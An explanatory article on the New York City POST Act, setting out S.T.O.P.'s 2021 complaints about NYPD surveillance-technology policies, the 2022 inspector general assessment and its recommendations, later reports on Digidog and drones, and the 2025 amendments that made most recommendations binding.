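# S.T.O.P. and the NYPD's compliance with the POST Act: the 2022 inspector general's report and its aftermath

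## What does the POST Act require, and why did S.T.O.P. call the NYPD's policies boilerplate?

The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, a 2020 New York City law, requires the city's police department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses. It also requires a city watchdog to check whether the police follow those policies. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a privacy group that campaigned for the law, read the first policies in early 2021 and accused the NYPD of violating the act.

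S.T.O.P. is a nonprofit that advocates and litigates against what it considers excessive state and local surveillance. S.T.O.P. (2021) told the police commissioner that it was founded partly to get the POST Act enacted, and in *Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act* (2023) it describes itself as a lead supporter of the bill. It was concerned partly because the NYPD could buy equipment with federal grants and private donations, outside the City Council's oversight. Other groups also did much of the work on the bill. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, helped draft it, and the bill's sponsor, Council Member Vanessa Gibson, thanked half a dozen organizations by name in a joint statement with S.T.O.P. (2021).

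### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 65* (2020), which the mayor signed on July 15, 2020, defines surveillance technology broadly. The term covers equipment, software or systems that can collect, keep, process or share "audio, video, location, thermal, biometric, or similar information" and that the NYPD operates or directs. The law exempts routine office equipment, parking ticket devices, internal communications technology and cameras that protect city infrastructure. For everything else the NYPD must write an "impact and use policy" covering ten areas:

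1. what the technology can do;
2. the rules and restrictions on its use, including whether the police obtain court authorization;
3. safeguards against unauthorized access, including encryption and access controls;
4. policies or practices on retaining, accessing and using the data;
5. how members of the public can obtain the data;
6. whether outside entities have access, whether each is local, state, federal or private, what type of data is involved, and what restrictions the NYPD places on them;
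7. whether users must have training;
8. internal audit and oversight;
9. any tests or reports on health and safety;
10. any potentially disparate impacts of the policy, meaning heavier effects, intended or not, on groups that the city's human rights law protects.

For technology already in use, the NYPD had 180 days to post draft policies. The public then had 45 days to comment, and the commissioner had another 45 days to consider the comments and post final policies. For a new technology, the NYPD must post a draft policy at least 90 days before first use. Enhancing an existing tool or using it in a new way requires only an addendum, and the law sets no waiting period for it.

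The law also amended the city charter to require annual audits by the Department of Investigation (DOI), the watchdog for city agencies. DOI's inspector general for the NYPD must assess whether the police follow their published policies, describe known or suspected violations, and publish any recommendations for revising the policies. The inspector general therefore judges the police by policies the police wrote, which are hard to violate or audit if they are vague.

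All of these requirements concern disclosure. The law does not give the Council or anyone else the power to approve or refuse a technology. This was deliberate. Michael Price, then counsel at the Brennan Center, explained in NY Press' *New bill aims to keep tabs on NYPD surveillance* that other places had let their legislatures approve or deny police technologies, while the New York bill was strictly for oversight and transparency. The NYPD also does not have to respond to the public's comments, a weakness that the faculty director of New York University's Policing Project pointed out to the Council while the bill was pending.

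### S.T.O.P.'s letters of February 25, 2021

The NYPD posted 36 draft policies on January 11, 2021, the last day the law allowed. S.T.O.P. told supporters in *We Need Your Voice!* that it was at first "pleasantly surprised", and it granted that the drafts held some important revelations. In a scorecard on its longer campaign page, also titled *Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act*, it credits three policies with new information: those on cryptocurrency analysis, WiFi geolocation and "internet attribution management infrastructure". It considered the rest mostly boilerplate, with the same text pasted into policies for different technologies.

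On the last day for comments, S.T.O.P. sent Police Commissioner Dermot Shea separate letters about the drafts for different technologies. In its letters on digital cameras, body-worn cameras and data analysis tools, for example, S.T.O.P. alleged that each policy was so inadequate that it violated the Act. Because this is a legal claim, each objection needs to be checked against the ten areas.

S.T.O.P. objected most strongly that the digital camera draft gave no make, model or manufacturer. Its letter demanded the name of every camera system and of every company involved in making or running it. S.T.O.P. said lawmakers had required a comprehensive listing of tools. They may have wanted one, but the ten areas a policy must cover don't mention vendors, products or models. The closest requirement is to describe a tool's capabilities, which the NYPD can do without naming the manufacturer. S.T.O.P.'s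 argument from the law's purpose is stronger. The bill grew out of the department's habit of buying tools that the public learned about years later, and a policy with no product names does little to end that.

The objection is stronger in the letter on data analysis tools, where S.T.O.P. (2021) made it in almost the same words. Most readers know roughly what a digital camera does, but "data analysis tool" could describe a spreadsheet or a system that predicts crime. Without a product name, an outside expert has little to test.

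**Data sharing.** S.T.O.P. criticized a sentence in all three drafts that said agencies at every level of government have "limited access" to the NYPD's computer and case management systems, without naming any of them. According to S.T.O.P., the Act requires the NYPD to list every entity with access. S.T.O.P. also asked how often each agency uses that access and what limits apply, and it requested copies of the agreements.

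The statute supports part of this criticism. Under the sixth area, the NYPD must disclose the kind of entity, the type of data and any restrictions. The sentence S.T.O.P. quoted covers the kind of entity but not the type of data. But the law does not clearly require the NYPD to name individual agencies, and it does not require the department to report the frequency of access or publish contracts.

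The letters differ most from one another on retention, and S.T.O.P.'s legal case looks strongest there. S.T.O.P. found no retention period in the drafts for digital cameras and data analysis tools, only a reference to "applicable laws, regulations, and New York City and NYPD policies". The fourth area requires the NYPD to set out its policies or practices on retention, and a reference to unnamed policies does not seem to do so. S.T.O.P. (2021) conceded that the draft for body-worn cameras contained some retention information. It objected that an individual employee often decides whether to keep a video, which is a complaint about the rule more than about its disclosure.

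The scorecard is consistent with the letters on this point. It marks 10 of the 36 policies as giving retention periods, including the policy for body-worn cameras but not those for the other two technologies.

**Bias.** The tenth area is disparate impact. S.T.O.P. said the NYPD had ignored it and had instead stated that the department "prohibits the use of racial and bias-based profiling". S.T.O.P. called this absurd given the department's history. Even apart from that history, the statement doesn't address disparate impact, because a ban on profiling is a rule about officers' motives, and disparate impact can arise without any bad motive, for instance if the police put more cameras in some neighborhoods than in others. The law's wording did leave the NYPD some room, since it refers to the impacts of the *policy* and not of the technology, and the department later relied on that distinction.

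The NYPD had written that its cameras use no facial recognition. In the two camera letters, S.T.O.P. replied that nothing in either draft stops the police from running the images through a separate facial recognition system afterward.

S.T.O.P.'s complaints about security and training are weaker as claims of illegality. The drafts listed standard security measures such as two-factor authentication and encrypted connections, and S.T.O.P. compared this to calling a car safe because its seatbelts work. That may be a fair criticism of the department's security, but the law requires a description of safeguards, including whether encryption and access controls exist, and the drafts gave one. S.T.O.P. also called the training sections grossly insufficient because each was little more than a single line, promising "command level training" for digital cameras and data analysis tools and "classroom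 and practical training" for body-worn cameras. However, the law requires the NYPD to disclose only whether it requires training.

In the same letters, S.T.O.P. called the POST Act one of the weakest laws of its type in the country, contrasting it with others that require approval of purchases, ban nondisclosure agreements or let private citizens sue. It then concluded that the NYPD was "breaking the law". Both statements can be true, but a law that requires less is harder to break. S.T.O.P. could cite the Act's wording for its complaints about retention and types of shared data, but its complaint about vendor names was mostly based on what it wanted the law to require.

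Like the policies they criticize, S.T.O.P.'s letters share most of their text, and the one on body-worn cameras still refers to what the policy says about "digital cameras". An advocacy group has no legal duty to write each letter afresh, and if the NYPD used one paragraph 36 times, one reply may be enough. But the letters are better evidence of repetition across the policies than of what was missing for any single technology.

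### What other groups added

S.T.O.P. also signed a letter, dated a day earlier, from a coalition of 14 organizations and scholars. The letter, which the Brennan Center for Justice published as *New York City Police Department (NYPD) Impact & Use Policies* (2021), contains several arguments that are missing from the three letters above.

The coalition wrote that 98.5% of the people in the NYPD's database of alleged gang members were nonwhite: 66% were Black and 31.7% Latino, compared with 24.3% and 29.2% of the city's population. The draft policy for the database did not address this. Such figures do not by themselves prove discrimination, but a reader would expect to find this kind of information under the heading of disparate impact.

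The coalition also questioned how much the few specific retention rules would do in practice. The drone policy limited storage to 30 days, with exceptions for civil litigation, subpoenas, public records requests and other legal processes. The coalition argued that at least one of these exceptions nearly always applies, so the limit would have little effect. It also noted that some drafts mentioned a possible audit without giving a schedule, a method or a person responsible. It cited a public records lawsuit that showed the NYPD's predictive policing system was not set up to keep records of its own outputs, which would leave a later audit with little to examine.

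The coalition thought the NYPD's stock assurance that it does not share information "in furtherance of immigration enforcement" was misleading, because the department works on gang cases with an investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement and takes part in a joint terrorism task force. Data could reach immigration authorities through those routes regardless of why it was originally shared.

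The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), another signatory, published its own critique, *The NYPD Published Its Arsenal of Surveillance Tech. Here's What We Learned*. The NYCLU pointed out that police can combine tools by running facial recognition on footage from some 20,000 cameras they can access, and that readers would not learn this from reading each policy separately. It also noted that the eight-page draft on facial recognition had only one sentence, near the end, about the technology's reported inaccuracies.

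The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, signed the joint letter and filed separate comments, which the Brennan Center for Justice (2021) collected with those of other groups. It went further than S.T.O.P.'s letters by taking its claim that the NYPD had violated the POST Act to the inspector general. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022), the inspector general received no other document making that argument. The inspector general used Legal Aid's document only as background, because the audit duty covers violations of the NYPD's policies and Legal Aid was alleging a violation of the Act itself, a kind of complaint the law did not clearly assign to anyone.

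### What the NYPD did with the comments

The NYPD received 7,819 comments. It told the inspector general that 7,392 of them, about 95%, were potential spam, and that the rest were identical texts that people had sent through the websites of Amnesty International and S.T.O.P. Both groups had offered supporters a pre-filled template. Three NYPD attorneys reviewed the comments and decided what to change.

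These are the NYPD's own numbers, and they don't obviously include the long individual letters from S.T.O.P., the NYCLU and the coalition. S.T.O.P. emailed its letters, so the NYPD may have counted only what arrived through its website. Either way, the reviewers did address at least one substantive point, though hardly in the way the critics had hoped.

The NYPD had stated in nearly every draft that the technology used no artificial intelligence or machine learning. The coalition objected that "artificial intelligence" has no standard definition, so nobody could check the statement, and that it might well be wrong for tools such as facial recognition. On its campaign page, S.T.O.P. lists the denial about facial recognition first among the NYPD's "5 Biggest POST Act Lies", arguing that facial recognition is a form of artificial intelligence.

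The NYPD deleted both terms rather than adopt a definition and say which tools met it. The New York City Department of Investigation examined this change in the final policies on facial recognition and social network analysis. It found no violation, since the Act requires neither a definition nor any statement about artificial intelligence, but said the deletion had heightened public suspicion. The NYCLU found the same deletion throughout the final policies, including those for tools that, according to earlier reports, rely on such methods. One example is the software the NYPD uses to search social media, which the inspector general later described as using artificial intelligence. The deletion avoided a false denial for that tool, but the policy still didn't tell readers that the tool used artificial intelligence.

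The NYPD, by contrast, says on its POST Act page that it is committed to greater transparency "within the bounds of responsive, efficient, and effective policing". It says it sought a fair balance between the benefits of technology, individual privacy and the public's requests in the final policies, published on April 11, 2021. It also says it strengthened the drafts after the comments by adding information on capabilities and rules of use, clarifying when it needs court authorization, and explaining retention further.

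The last of these claims has some support. The final policies on license plate readers and social network analysis cite the state's schedule for keeping records and list the retention periods by type of case, from at least one year after closure for a traffic infraction to permanent retention for a homicide. This is much more detailed than the phrase S.T.O.P. had quoted from the digital camera draft. But it is also stock text that the NYPD put in most of the policies, and it does not specify when data from a particular device becomes part of a case record.

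The NYCLU judged that the department had edited the drafts only minimally, and an uncorrected error supports this. The coalition had quoted the drone draft's claim that built-in safeguards "mitigate the risk of impartial and biased law enforcement", where the writer must have meant "partial". All 36 final policies contain the same mistake.

S.T.O.P. did not change its view either. In *Above the Law*, an October 2021 study for the group, Manis and Cahn (2021) wrote that the Act "does not ask much" and that the NYPD had twice failed to comply with it.

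## Did the 2022 inspector general's report find that the NYPD broke the law?

The inspector general for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) concluded that the department had "largely complied" with the POST Act's limited requirements but had failed to meet two of them. The department's policies generally did not state what types of data outside bodies could receive, or what restrictions the NYPD placed on each of those bodies. The inspector general also objected that grouping, or covering several technologies with one policy, was contrary to the Act's intent. The New York City Department of Investigation (DOI) published these conclusions on November 3, 2022, in *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act*.

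### Why it was not an audit

The inspector general could not carry out the annual audit the Act requires, because most of the policies were too generic to check officers' conduct against. The office assessed the policies themselves instead, so its report contains no finding on whether officers follow them. DOI had received no complaints in 2021 that officers were breaking the policies, but that is weak evidence of compliance, because a breach of a vague rule is at least as hard for a member of the public to spot as for an auditor.

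The inspector general's staff read all 36 policies, in draft and final form, and interviewed NYPD officials, technology experts and groups that had worked on the bill. They went through the policy on license plate readers section by section and studied facial recognition and social media analysis in more depth. They also compared the Act with the laws of Seattle, San Francisco and Santa Clara County, California.

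To measure repetition, the inspector general's office marked the stock passages in the license plate policy and counted how many of the 36 policies contained identical or nearly identical text.

| Area the policy must cover | Policies with the stock text |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 0 (0%) |
| Rules on use | 30 (83%) |
| Safeguards against unauthorized access | 33 (92%) |
| Retention, access and use of data | 30 (83%) |
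| Public access to data | 34 (94%) |
| Outside entities | 24 (67%) |
| Training | 27 (75%) |
| Internal audit and oversight | 23 (64%) |
| Health and safety | 33 (92%) |
| Disparate impact | 31 (86%) |

These counts support S.T.O.P.'s complaint about boilerplate in nine of the ten areas. The exception is capabilities, where the NYPD wrote new text for each policy, although a policy that covered a group of tools described only their general capabilities. Repetition is not in itself a breach. The inspector general accepted that stock text may be enough where the rules are identical. Unsurprisingly, for example, 34 policies all tell the public to request data under the state's Freedom of Information Law.

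Stock text is harder to defend on health and safety. In 33 policies, the NYPD wrote that there were "no known health and safety issues" with the technology. It told the inspector general that it had done no new research, and it had not checked whether any tests or reports existed. The inspector general considered this statement adequate for license plate readers but not for every device, and noted that federal regulators already classify electronic devices by their potentially hazardous electromagnetic interference.

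The inspector general nevertheless considered the policies largely compliant, because each contained some information on all ten areas. That is a lenient test. Many more sections would fail if the Act were read as requiring useful information. S.T.O.P. could reasonably argue for that reading, but the inspector general did not adopt it.

### An example: how long the NYPD keeps license plate data

The license plate reader policy has fairly detailed retention rules, but an auditor still can't tell from them how long a given scan should be kept. The readers record a car's plate, an image of the car, and the time and place it passed. The NYPD wrote that it keeps this data for five years. In the same section, it listed the state's minimum retention periods for "case investigation records", such as five years after a case closes for a misdemeanor and 25 years for most felonies. It did not explain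 when a plate scan becomes a case investigation record, or how the two sets of periods relate to each other.

An auditor who found a seven-year-old scan of a car passing the scene of a burglary could not tell from the policy whether the NYPD should still have it. If the scan is ordinary license plate reader data, the five-year retention period has ended. If a detective saved it to the case file, the NYPD may have to keep it for decades, though the period depends on how the case ends, and a plea to a misdemeanor could shorten it.

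The inspector general asked the NYPD to explain how it classifies such data, but did not treat the gap as a failure to comply with the Act. Retention had looked like S.T.O.P.'s best legal argument against the draft policies, but the retention schedule the NYPD added to the final versions weakened that argument.

### The two requirements the NYPD failed to meet

The clearest findings against the NYPD concern outside access to data. The inspector general accepted that the NYPD's stock sentence about "local, state, and federal" agencies identified the kind of entity that has access. But the policies generally did not specify the type of data such an entity may receive, and the inspector general told the NYPD to "begin complying" with the provision requiring this.

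On safeguards, many NYPD policies said that the department's agreements require outside agencies to keep information secure and confidential. The inspector general found that this did not satisfy the Act because it did not specify the restrictions on each entity.

The NYPD may not always have known who had access to its data. When the inspector general asked for the terms of use of its social media analysis tool, the department could not produce them because it had bought the tool through the city's technology department. The inspector general was therefore unsure how the NYPD could report fully on who had access to the data.

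### Facial recognition and social media

The findings on facial recognition are mostly about police practice. NYPD staff submit a "probe" image, a picture of the person they want to identify, through a portal run by a federal drug-trafficking program, and software compares it with arrest photographs from New York and New Jersey. The NYPD keeps the original image, any edited versions and the possible matches. The federal program holds details of each search, including how likely it is that two images show the same person. The NYPD would have to request those records to check for misuse, such as a search unrelated to any investigation, and it had no policy of reviewing past searches.

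Investigators may edit a poor image before searching with it. Under the model practices the inspector general cited, they should document their changes and start with simple ones, such as cropping and rotating, then run a search. They may then correct color or sharpness, and only at the end alter the face itself, for example by filling in missing features. The NYPD reported no guidelines on the type, order or number of edits, and it kept no log of them. Some staff used Microsoft Paint. Others used Adobe Photoshop, but the NYPD did not require them to turn on its edit history. The inspector general was concerned because improper editing can lead to misidentification, and without a log nobody can later check how an investigator changed an image.

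In its published policy, the NYPD acknowledged research showing that some algorithms perform poorly on certain racial and ethnic groups. It then cited an unnamed federal study as suggesting that human review could reduce such errors. When the inspector general asked for the study, the NYPD pointed to one by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The inspector general found that it did not support the claim, because the interaction between humans and machines was outside its scope.

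The NYPD similarly kept no history of investigators' activity in its social media analysis program, and did not know whether the company that owned the program did. The policy said the tool was limited to public information and whatever users' privacy settings made visible. The inspector general called this accurate, but found that officers also created fake accounts and got the people they were watching to grant them access.

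None of this changed the conclusion that the facial recognition policy largely complied with the Act. The Act requires the NYPD to describe its audit mechanisms, and the department can do so accurately even if they are weak.

### The NYPD's legal arguments

The NYPD defended grouping by arguing that many of its tools work in the same way and that the Act does not require an inventory of every technology. It also said that grouping helped it meet the 180-day deadline and spared officers from memorizing repetitive policies. The last two may be good practical reasons, but they do not affect what the Act requires.

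The inspector general's reply relied on the Act's text. The definition of an impact and use policy refers to "a surveillance technology", in the singular. This argument is weak by itself, since lawmakers often use the singular to cover the plural as well. The 90-day wait before the first use of a new technology is a better argument, because it would do little if the department could put each new tool into an existing category and start using it at once. The Act also has a separate procedure, the addendum, for enhancements to existing technology, which implies that new technologies need something more.

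The NYPD later relied on that procedure. In April 2023 Mayor Eric Adams announced several new devices, including police robots and a launcher that fires GPS trackers at cars. The department told reporters that these were "enhancements" of cameras and GPS technologies it already used, so it needed only addenda and did not have to wait 90 days, according to City & State's *NYPD may be violating police surveillance transparency law* (2023).

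The answer therefore depends on what counts as one technology. The NYPD treated "situational awareness cameras" as a single technology and put the robot dog Digidog under that heading. On that reading, Digidog may be an enhancement of an existing technology, but if it is a separate technology, it needs its own policy. The inspector general's argument is stronger, because the NYPD's approach lets the department decide how much public notice it owes by choosing how broad to make its categories. But the office could not check each grouping, because the internal list the NYPD supplied did not describe what each tool could do and also grouped tools together. The office also acknowledged that the Act might be ambiguous and suggested that the City Council write the recommendations into law.

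The NYPD did better on disparate impact. It read the Act literally, as covering the effects of the written policy and not of the technology. The inspector general accepted that the Act does not require more, but recommended that the NYPD disclose the technology's effects anyway. The department had not done so in 31 of the 36 policies. The other five, on facial recognition, mobile X-ray equipment, the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, the gang database and data analysis tools, went further, although critics had faulted the drafts of the last two on this point.

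The inspector general did not press one objection to the NYPD's reading. The office noted that the law already forbids the NYPD to write a policy biased against protected groups. If so, a duty to disclose only the policy's own impacts would lead the NYPD to disclose almost nothing, and it is hard to see why the Council would have wanted it. Still, the NYPD's reading is what the Council's words most naturally mean.

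### The comparison with Seattle

Seattle's police published a 353-page report on license plate readers, comparable to the NYPD's policy on the same technology. It covers when and how often the readers operate, who decides where they go, whether the public can see them, which specific outside entities can access the data, and which experts the police consulted. The NYPD's policy omits most of this, and most of the omissions are lawful because the POST Act does not require the information.

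The inspector general found laws similar to the POST Act in at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities. Among the jurisdictions the office reviewed, New York was the only one that required neither community input nor a legislative decision on the selection and use of surveillance technology. The Act is also weaker than the city's rulemaking procedure, which requires agencies to advertise the chance to comment and put the comments on the public record. The inspector general urged the NYPD to voluntarily disclose more than the Act requires.

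### The 15 recommendations and the NYPD's response

Five of the recommendations concern the content of the policies. The inspector general asked the NYPD to write a separate policy for each technology, name every outside agency that can receive data, state the restrictions on each agency, describe the disparate impact of the technology itself, and do proper research on health and safety. Five more would give the inspector general the material for an audit, including an itemized list of technologies, quarterly updates, and the data terms in vendors' contracts. Three would have the NYPD track each time it shares data, set written rules for editing facial recognition images, and audit facial recognition searches. The other two would involve the public through press releases about new policies and a working group with outside experts.

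The NYPD did not publish the type of data each outside entity may receive, which was one of its plainest failures to comply with the POST Act. Oddly, the inspector general discussed this failure only in the body of the report and did not recommend correcting it.

The recommendations are non-binding, but the NYPD must respond to each report within 90 days. It had accepted none of them by March 2023, according to OIG-NYPD's *Ninth Annual Report* (2023), which listed 14 as rejected and one, on press releases, as "under consideration". The Brennan Center's *NYPD Continues to Dodge Surveillance Transparency Laws* (2024) instead put the number accepted at one.

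The NYPD rejected ten of the 14 recommendations, saying it already complied with the Act. In the other four, the inspector general asked for technology lists and contract terms. The department had promised access to the data needed for audits "as consistent with the law", and the inspector general at first counted two of the four as accepted in principle. On March 9, 2023, the inspector general's office wrote again to ask for the material. It had received no answer when it published its annual report three weeks later, so it marked all four as rejected.

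The NYPD's reason for rejecting several recommendations was legally sound. OIG-NYPD agreed that the Act does not expressly require the department to name outside agencies, track its data sharing, audit its facial recognition unit or give the inspector general a breakdown of data types. Jocelyn Strauber, who headed DOI, later told the City Council that her office had made recommendations that "went outside the statutory requirement" and that the NYPD rejected a very large majority of them (transcript in citymeetings.nyc, *Reasons for NYPD's lower agreement rate with DOI recommendations*, 2025). But the NYPD gave the same reason for refusing to stop grouping and refusing to list the restrictions on each outside agency, without answering the inspector general's finding that it did not fully comply on those points.

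By early 2026, after the Council had amended the Act, the NYPD had implemented six of the 15 recommendations and still rejected three, according to *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2026).

### Where S.T.O.P. went further than the inspector general

S.T.O.P. (2022) welcomed the report the day it came out, accurately describing it as detailing the NYPD's "failure to fully comply" with the Act. Its statement's headline referred to "NYPD violations", which is defensible given the findings on outside access. But Albert Fox Cahn, the group's executive director, said, "When the police break the law, it's a scandal," and the statement did not mention that the inspector general thought the NYPD had largely complied.

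S.T.O.P.'s list of key findings also puts the missing safeguards and the grouping beside the failure to address bias, so a reader would take all of them for violations. The inspector general did find fault under the Act with the first two, but found that the NYPD had largely done what the Act required on bias.

The gap widened in March 2023, when S.T.O.P. (2023) announced that the inspector general had found that the "NYPD Breaks Surveillance Law". S.T.O.P. was responding to an annual report that covered the inspector general's reviews since 2015. Its section on the POST Act mainly summarized the 2022 findings and recorded the NYPD's replies. S.T.O.P. wrote that the NYPD had rejected more than 93% of the recommendations for how to "fully comply" with the Act. The NYPD had rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations (93.3%), but S.T.O.P. described them incorrectly, because several went beyond what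 the Act requires.

Some news coverage made the same mistake. Seitz, in *NYPD is refusing to comply with NYC's new surveillance tech laws*, reported that the inspector general had faulted the department for missing the Act's deadline to publish policies on existing technologies, but the inspector general had found that the department met that deadline. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* was more accurate in describing the department as following the letter of the law rather than its spirit, though that description is slightly too favorable to the department on outside access.

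S.T.O.P. claimed that the NYPD had broken the law, but it also wanted a stronger law. In the 2022 statement, Cahn called both for strengthening the Act and for the NYPD to follow the existing one "as it's written". In April 2023 he told City & State that S.T.O.P. belonged to a coalition drafting bills to codify all of the inspector general's recommendations. Such bills would settle a dispute over what the Act already meant on grouping, and would turn most of the other recommendations into new duties for the NYPD.

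## Which gaps did the 2025 amendments to the POST Act close?

The 2025 amendments closed most of the gaps in what the NYPD has to disclose. The department must now name the outside bodies that can see its data and the makers of its equipment, and describe how each technology may affect protected groups. But the City Council did not change the rule on retention periods, and it created no penalty or right to sue if the NYPD fails to comply.

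Council members first introduced versions of the amendments in 2023. Two more reports by the inspector general in 2024 strengthened the case for them, the first largely because of its findings about a robot dog.

### Digidog and the camera policy

Digidog is the NYPD's name for Spot, a 70-pound, four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that an officer steers with a tablet. The NYPD leased one and used it three times in 2021. New Yorkers and elected officials objected to its cost and saw it as a threat to civil liberties, and the city retired it that April. In January 2023, under a new mayor, the department bought two robots that were more advanced.

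The NYPD did not write a policy for the new robots, so the public had no draft to comment on and there was no 90-day wait before the robots arrived. In 2021 the department had mentioned Digidog in its policy on "situational awareness cameras", which let officers look inside barricaded or dangerous places before they enter. It said this policy already covered Digidog, so it did not publish an addendum. It defended its other new tools as "enhancements" of technologies that already had policies.

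In *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report*, published by the New York City Department of Investigation in May 2024, the inspector general rejected the idea that Digidog was just another camera. Each new robot had a thermal camera and a three-foot arm that could open doors and lift about 24 pounds. The NYPD had also bought a 3D-mapping laser scanner and a gas detector. The camera policy did not mention any of this equipment in connection with Digidog.

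Some of what the policy said was wrong. The NYPD wrote that there were "no known health and safety issues" with the cameras, while the manufacturer warns in its guides of broken bones, amputated fingers and death. The manufacturer also advises against using the robot in homes, and the NYPD had deployed one in a residential setting in July 2023. An internal guide banned officers from arming the robot, but the NYPD left the ban out of the public policy, where it might have reassured people.

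The inspector general concluded that Digidog had needed its own policy since 2021, but sided with the NYPD on the other four technologies in the report:

- K5, a 400-pound security robot that patrolled the Times Square subway station at night;
- StarChase, which attaches GPS trackers to fleeing cars;
- an app that checks fingerprints;
- an app that shows police data about a place when an officer points a phone at it.

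The inspector general accepted that all four were enhancements or new uses of existing technology, so an addendum was enough. StarChase, for example, attaches its tracker in a new way but then works like the NYPD's other GPS devices.

However, the NYPD had not disclosed everything the Act requires about these four either. It did not adequately explain the special rules for StarChase, which officers can use without a search warrant, unlike the department's other GPS trackers. It also reported no known safety issues with K5, although a K5 had run over a 16-month-old child at a shopping center in 2016.

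This was less than the critics had asked for. The Legal Aid Society had complained to the inspector general in June 2023 that the tools announced in April needed new policies, but the inspector general agreed only about Digidog. S.T.O.P. welcomed the report without mentioning the other four technologies. It listed as a key finding that the NYPD had "largely failed to address the bias of its surveillance tools", but the inspector general had written that the camera policy "technically complies" with the Act on disparate impact.

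The inspector general's December 2024 report was about drones. The NYPD's policy stated that one technical unit operated and supervised every flight, but the New York City Department of Investigation found that several other units ran their own drone programs. The policy also did not disclose that some drones could fly autonomously, map their surroundings or break windows. The inspector general could not check whether flights followed the policy, because the NYPD supplied records for only one bureau. The NYPD (2025) accepted all ten recommendations in March 2025. One was to disclose the disparate impact of the drones themselves, which the Act did not yet require.

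### From the 2023 bills to the 2025 vote

The Council first heard the amendments in December 2023, as Intros 1193, 1195 and 1207. Police officials said they were complying with the Act and strongly opposed the bills (City & State, 2023). They argued that more disclosure would tie the department up in reporting and help criminals and terrorists, according to Biometric Update's *NYC argues over increased scrutiny for police use of facial recognition*. DOI and the city comptroller, Brad Lander, broadly supported the bills. The bills lapsed when the Council's session ended.

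Council members reintroduced the three bills in 2024. On February 28, Amanda Farías introduced Intro 168, which covered what the NYPD must give DOI, and Julie Won introduced Intro 480, which covered the content of the policies. The third bill, on facial recognition, returned as Intro 233.

By the next hearing, on February 19, 2025, the NYPD had softened its position. Michael Gerber, its deputy commissioner for legal matters, still opposed Intro 480 as drafted because it required a separate policy for every technology, even one that overlapped with a technology already covered by a policy. According to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's concerns and negotiations regarding Intro 480* (2025), he warned that the department might have to write a new policy and wait 90 days whenever it upgraded officers' phones or bought a different camera model. But he also described months of "detailed and productive"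 talks with advocacy groups about a compromise.

Gerber conceded a good deal on grouping. In citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance with POST Act and IUP grouping practices* (2025), Gerber called the department's interpretation and the inspector general's both "possible readings of the statute", and promised to break up some of the policies. Gerber said a separate policy for Digidog was "about to happen". The policy took another year. The NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) is dated February 4, 2026, and groups Digidog with two other robots.

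DOI's commissioner, Jocelyn Strauber, supported all three bills. According to *Testimony of DOI Commissioner Jocelyn E. Strauber on the POST Act* (Strauber, 2025), the bills corresponded to 11 of the 15 recommendations from 2022, and the NYPD was still rejecting nine of those 11. It had accepted the recommendation on separate policies and agreed in principle to give DOI an itemized list of its technologies.

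S.T.O.P. supported Intros 168 and 480 but took no position on Intro 233. Its legal director, David Siffert, said in citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by David Siffert* (2025) that the group does not think police should use facial recognition at all. He said that adopting policies for it "won't be actively harmful", but urged the Council to ban it instead. This position is consistent, but it meant that S.T.O.P. did not back a bill that would address some of the inspector general's most specific criticisms from 2022, such as the lack of any log of edited images.

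On April 10, 2025, the Committee on Public Safety approved amended versions of the bills, voting 11-0 for Intros 168-A and 233-A and 9-2 for Intro 480-A, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Vote outcome on proposed introductions 168-A, 233-A, and 480-A* (2025). The full Council passed all three that day. Mayor Eric Adams neither signed nor vetoed them, and they became law in May.

### Which recommendations became binding

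Three laws passed by the New York City Council in 2025 made most of the 2022 recommendations binding, though several only in part. Intro 168-A became *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025), Intro 233-A became *Local Law No. 55 of 2025* (2025), and Intro 480-A became *Local Law No. 56 of 2025* (2025).

| What the inspector general asked for in 2022 | Binding? | What the law now requires |
|---|---|---|
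| A separate policy for each technology | Mostly | A separate policy for technologies that "differ in function" (Local Law 56) |
| The names of outside agencies that can receive data | Yes | Names in each public policy (Local Law 56) |
| The safeguards or restrictions on each agency | Yes | Specific safeguards or restrictions for each one, in the public policy (Local Law 56) |
| The disparate impact of the technology itself | Yes | Potential impacts of both the technology and the policy (Local Law 56) |
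| Research on health and safety | Yes | A yearly search for evidence of physical hazards (Local Law 56) |
| An itemized list of technologies | Yes, for DOI only | A list on request (Local Law 54) |
| Quarterly updates to the list | In part, for DOI only | Updates twice a year (Local Law 54) |
| Data terms in vendors' contracts | Yes, for DOI only | Access and retention terms (Local Law 54) |
| A record of each time the NYPD shares data | In part | An internal log that leaves out most sharing with other government bodies (Local Law 56) |
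| Written rules for editing facial recognition images | Yes | Public guidelines, plus a record of each edit and a copy of each edited image (Local Law 55) |
| Audits of facial recognition searches | In part | Yearly published counts of searches and results (Local Law 55) |
| Press releases on new policies, and a working group with outside experts | No | Nothing |

**Separate policies.** As a compromise on grouping, the NYPD only has to update an existing policy when a new product does the same job as an old one but has a different maker or a substantially different form. Routine software updates and replacements require no policy change unless they materially change what the technology can do, which answers Gerber's objection about phones and cameras.

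The Council also gave examples of distinct technologies, including drones, fixed cameras and cameras on autonomous robots. Under that wording, a robot like K5 would apparently need its own policy, although the inspector general had accepted an addendum for it. The law is looser than the inspector general's advice in another respect, because it allows technologies to be grouped by function alone, while the inspector general would have required them to be similar in both capability and manner of use.

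The 2025 amendments require the NYPD to publish the manufacturer and product name of each technology. S.T.O.P. had demanded this disclosure most strongly in 2021, when the Act did not clearly require it. The NYPD may withhold a name that is not already public if disclosure would endanger people or interfere with an active investigation, but it must publish a specific explanation and cannot withhold the name from DOI.

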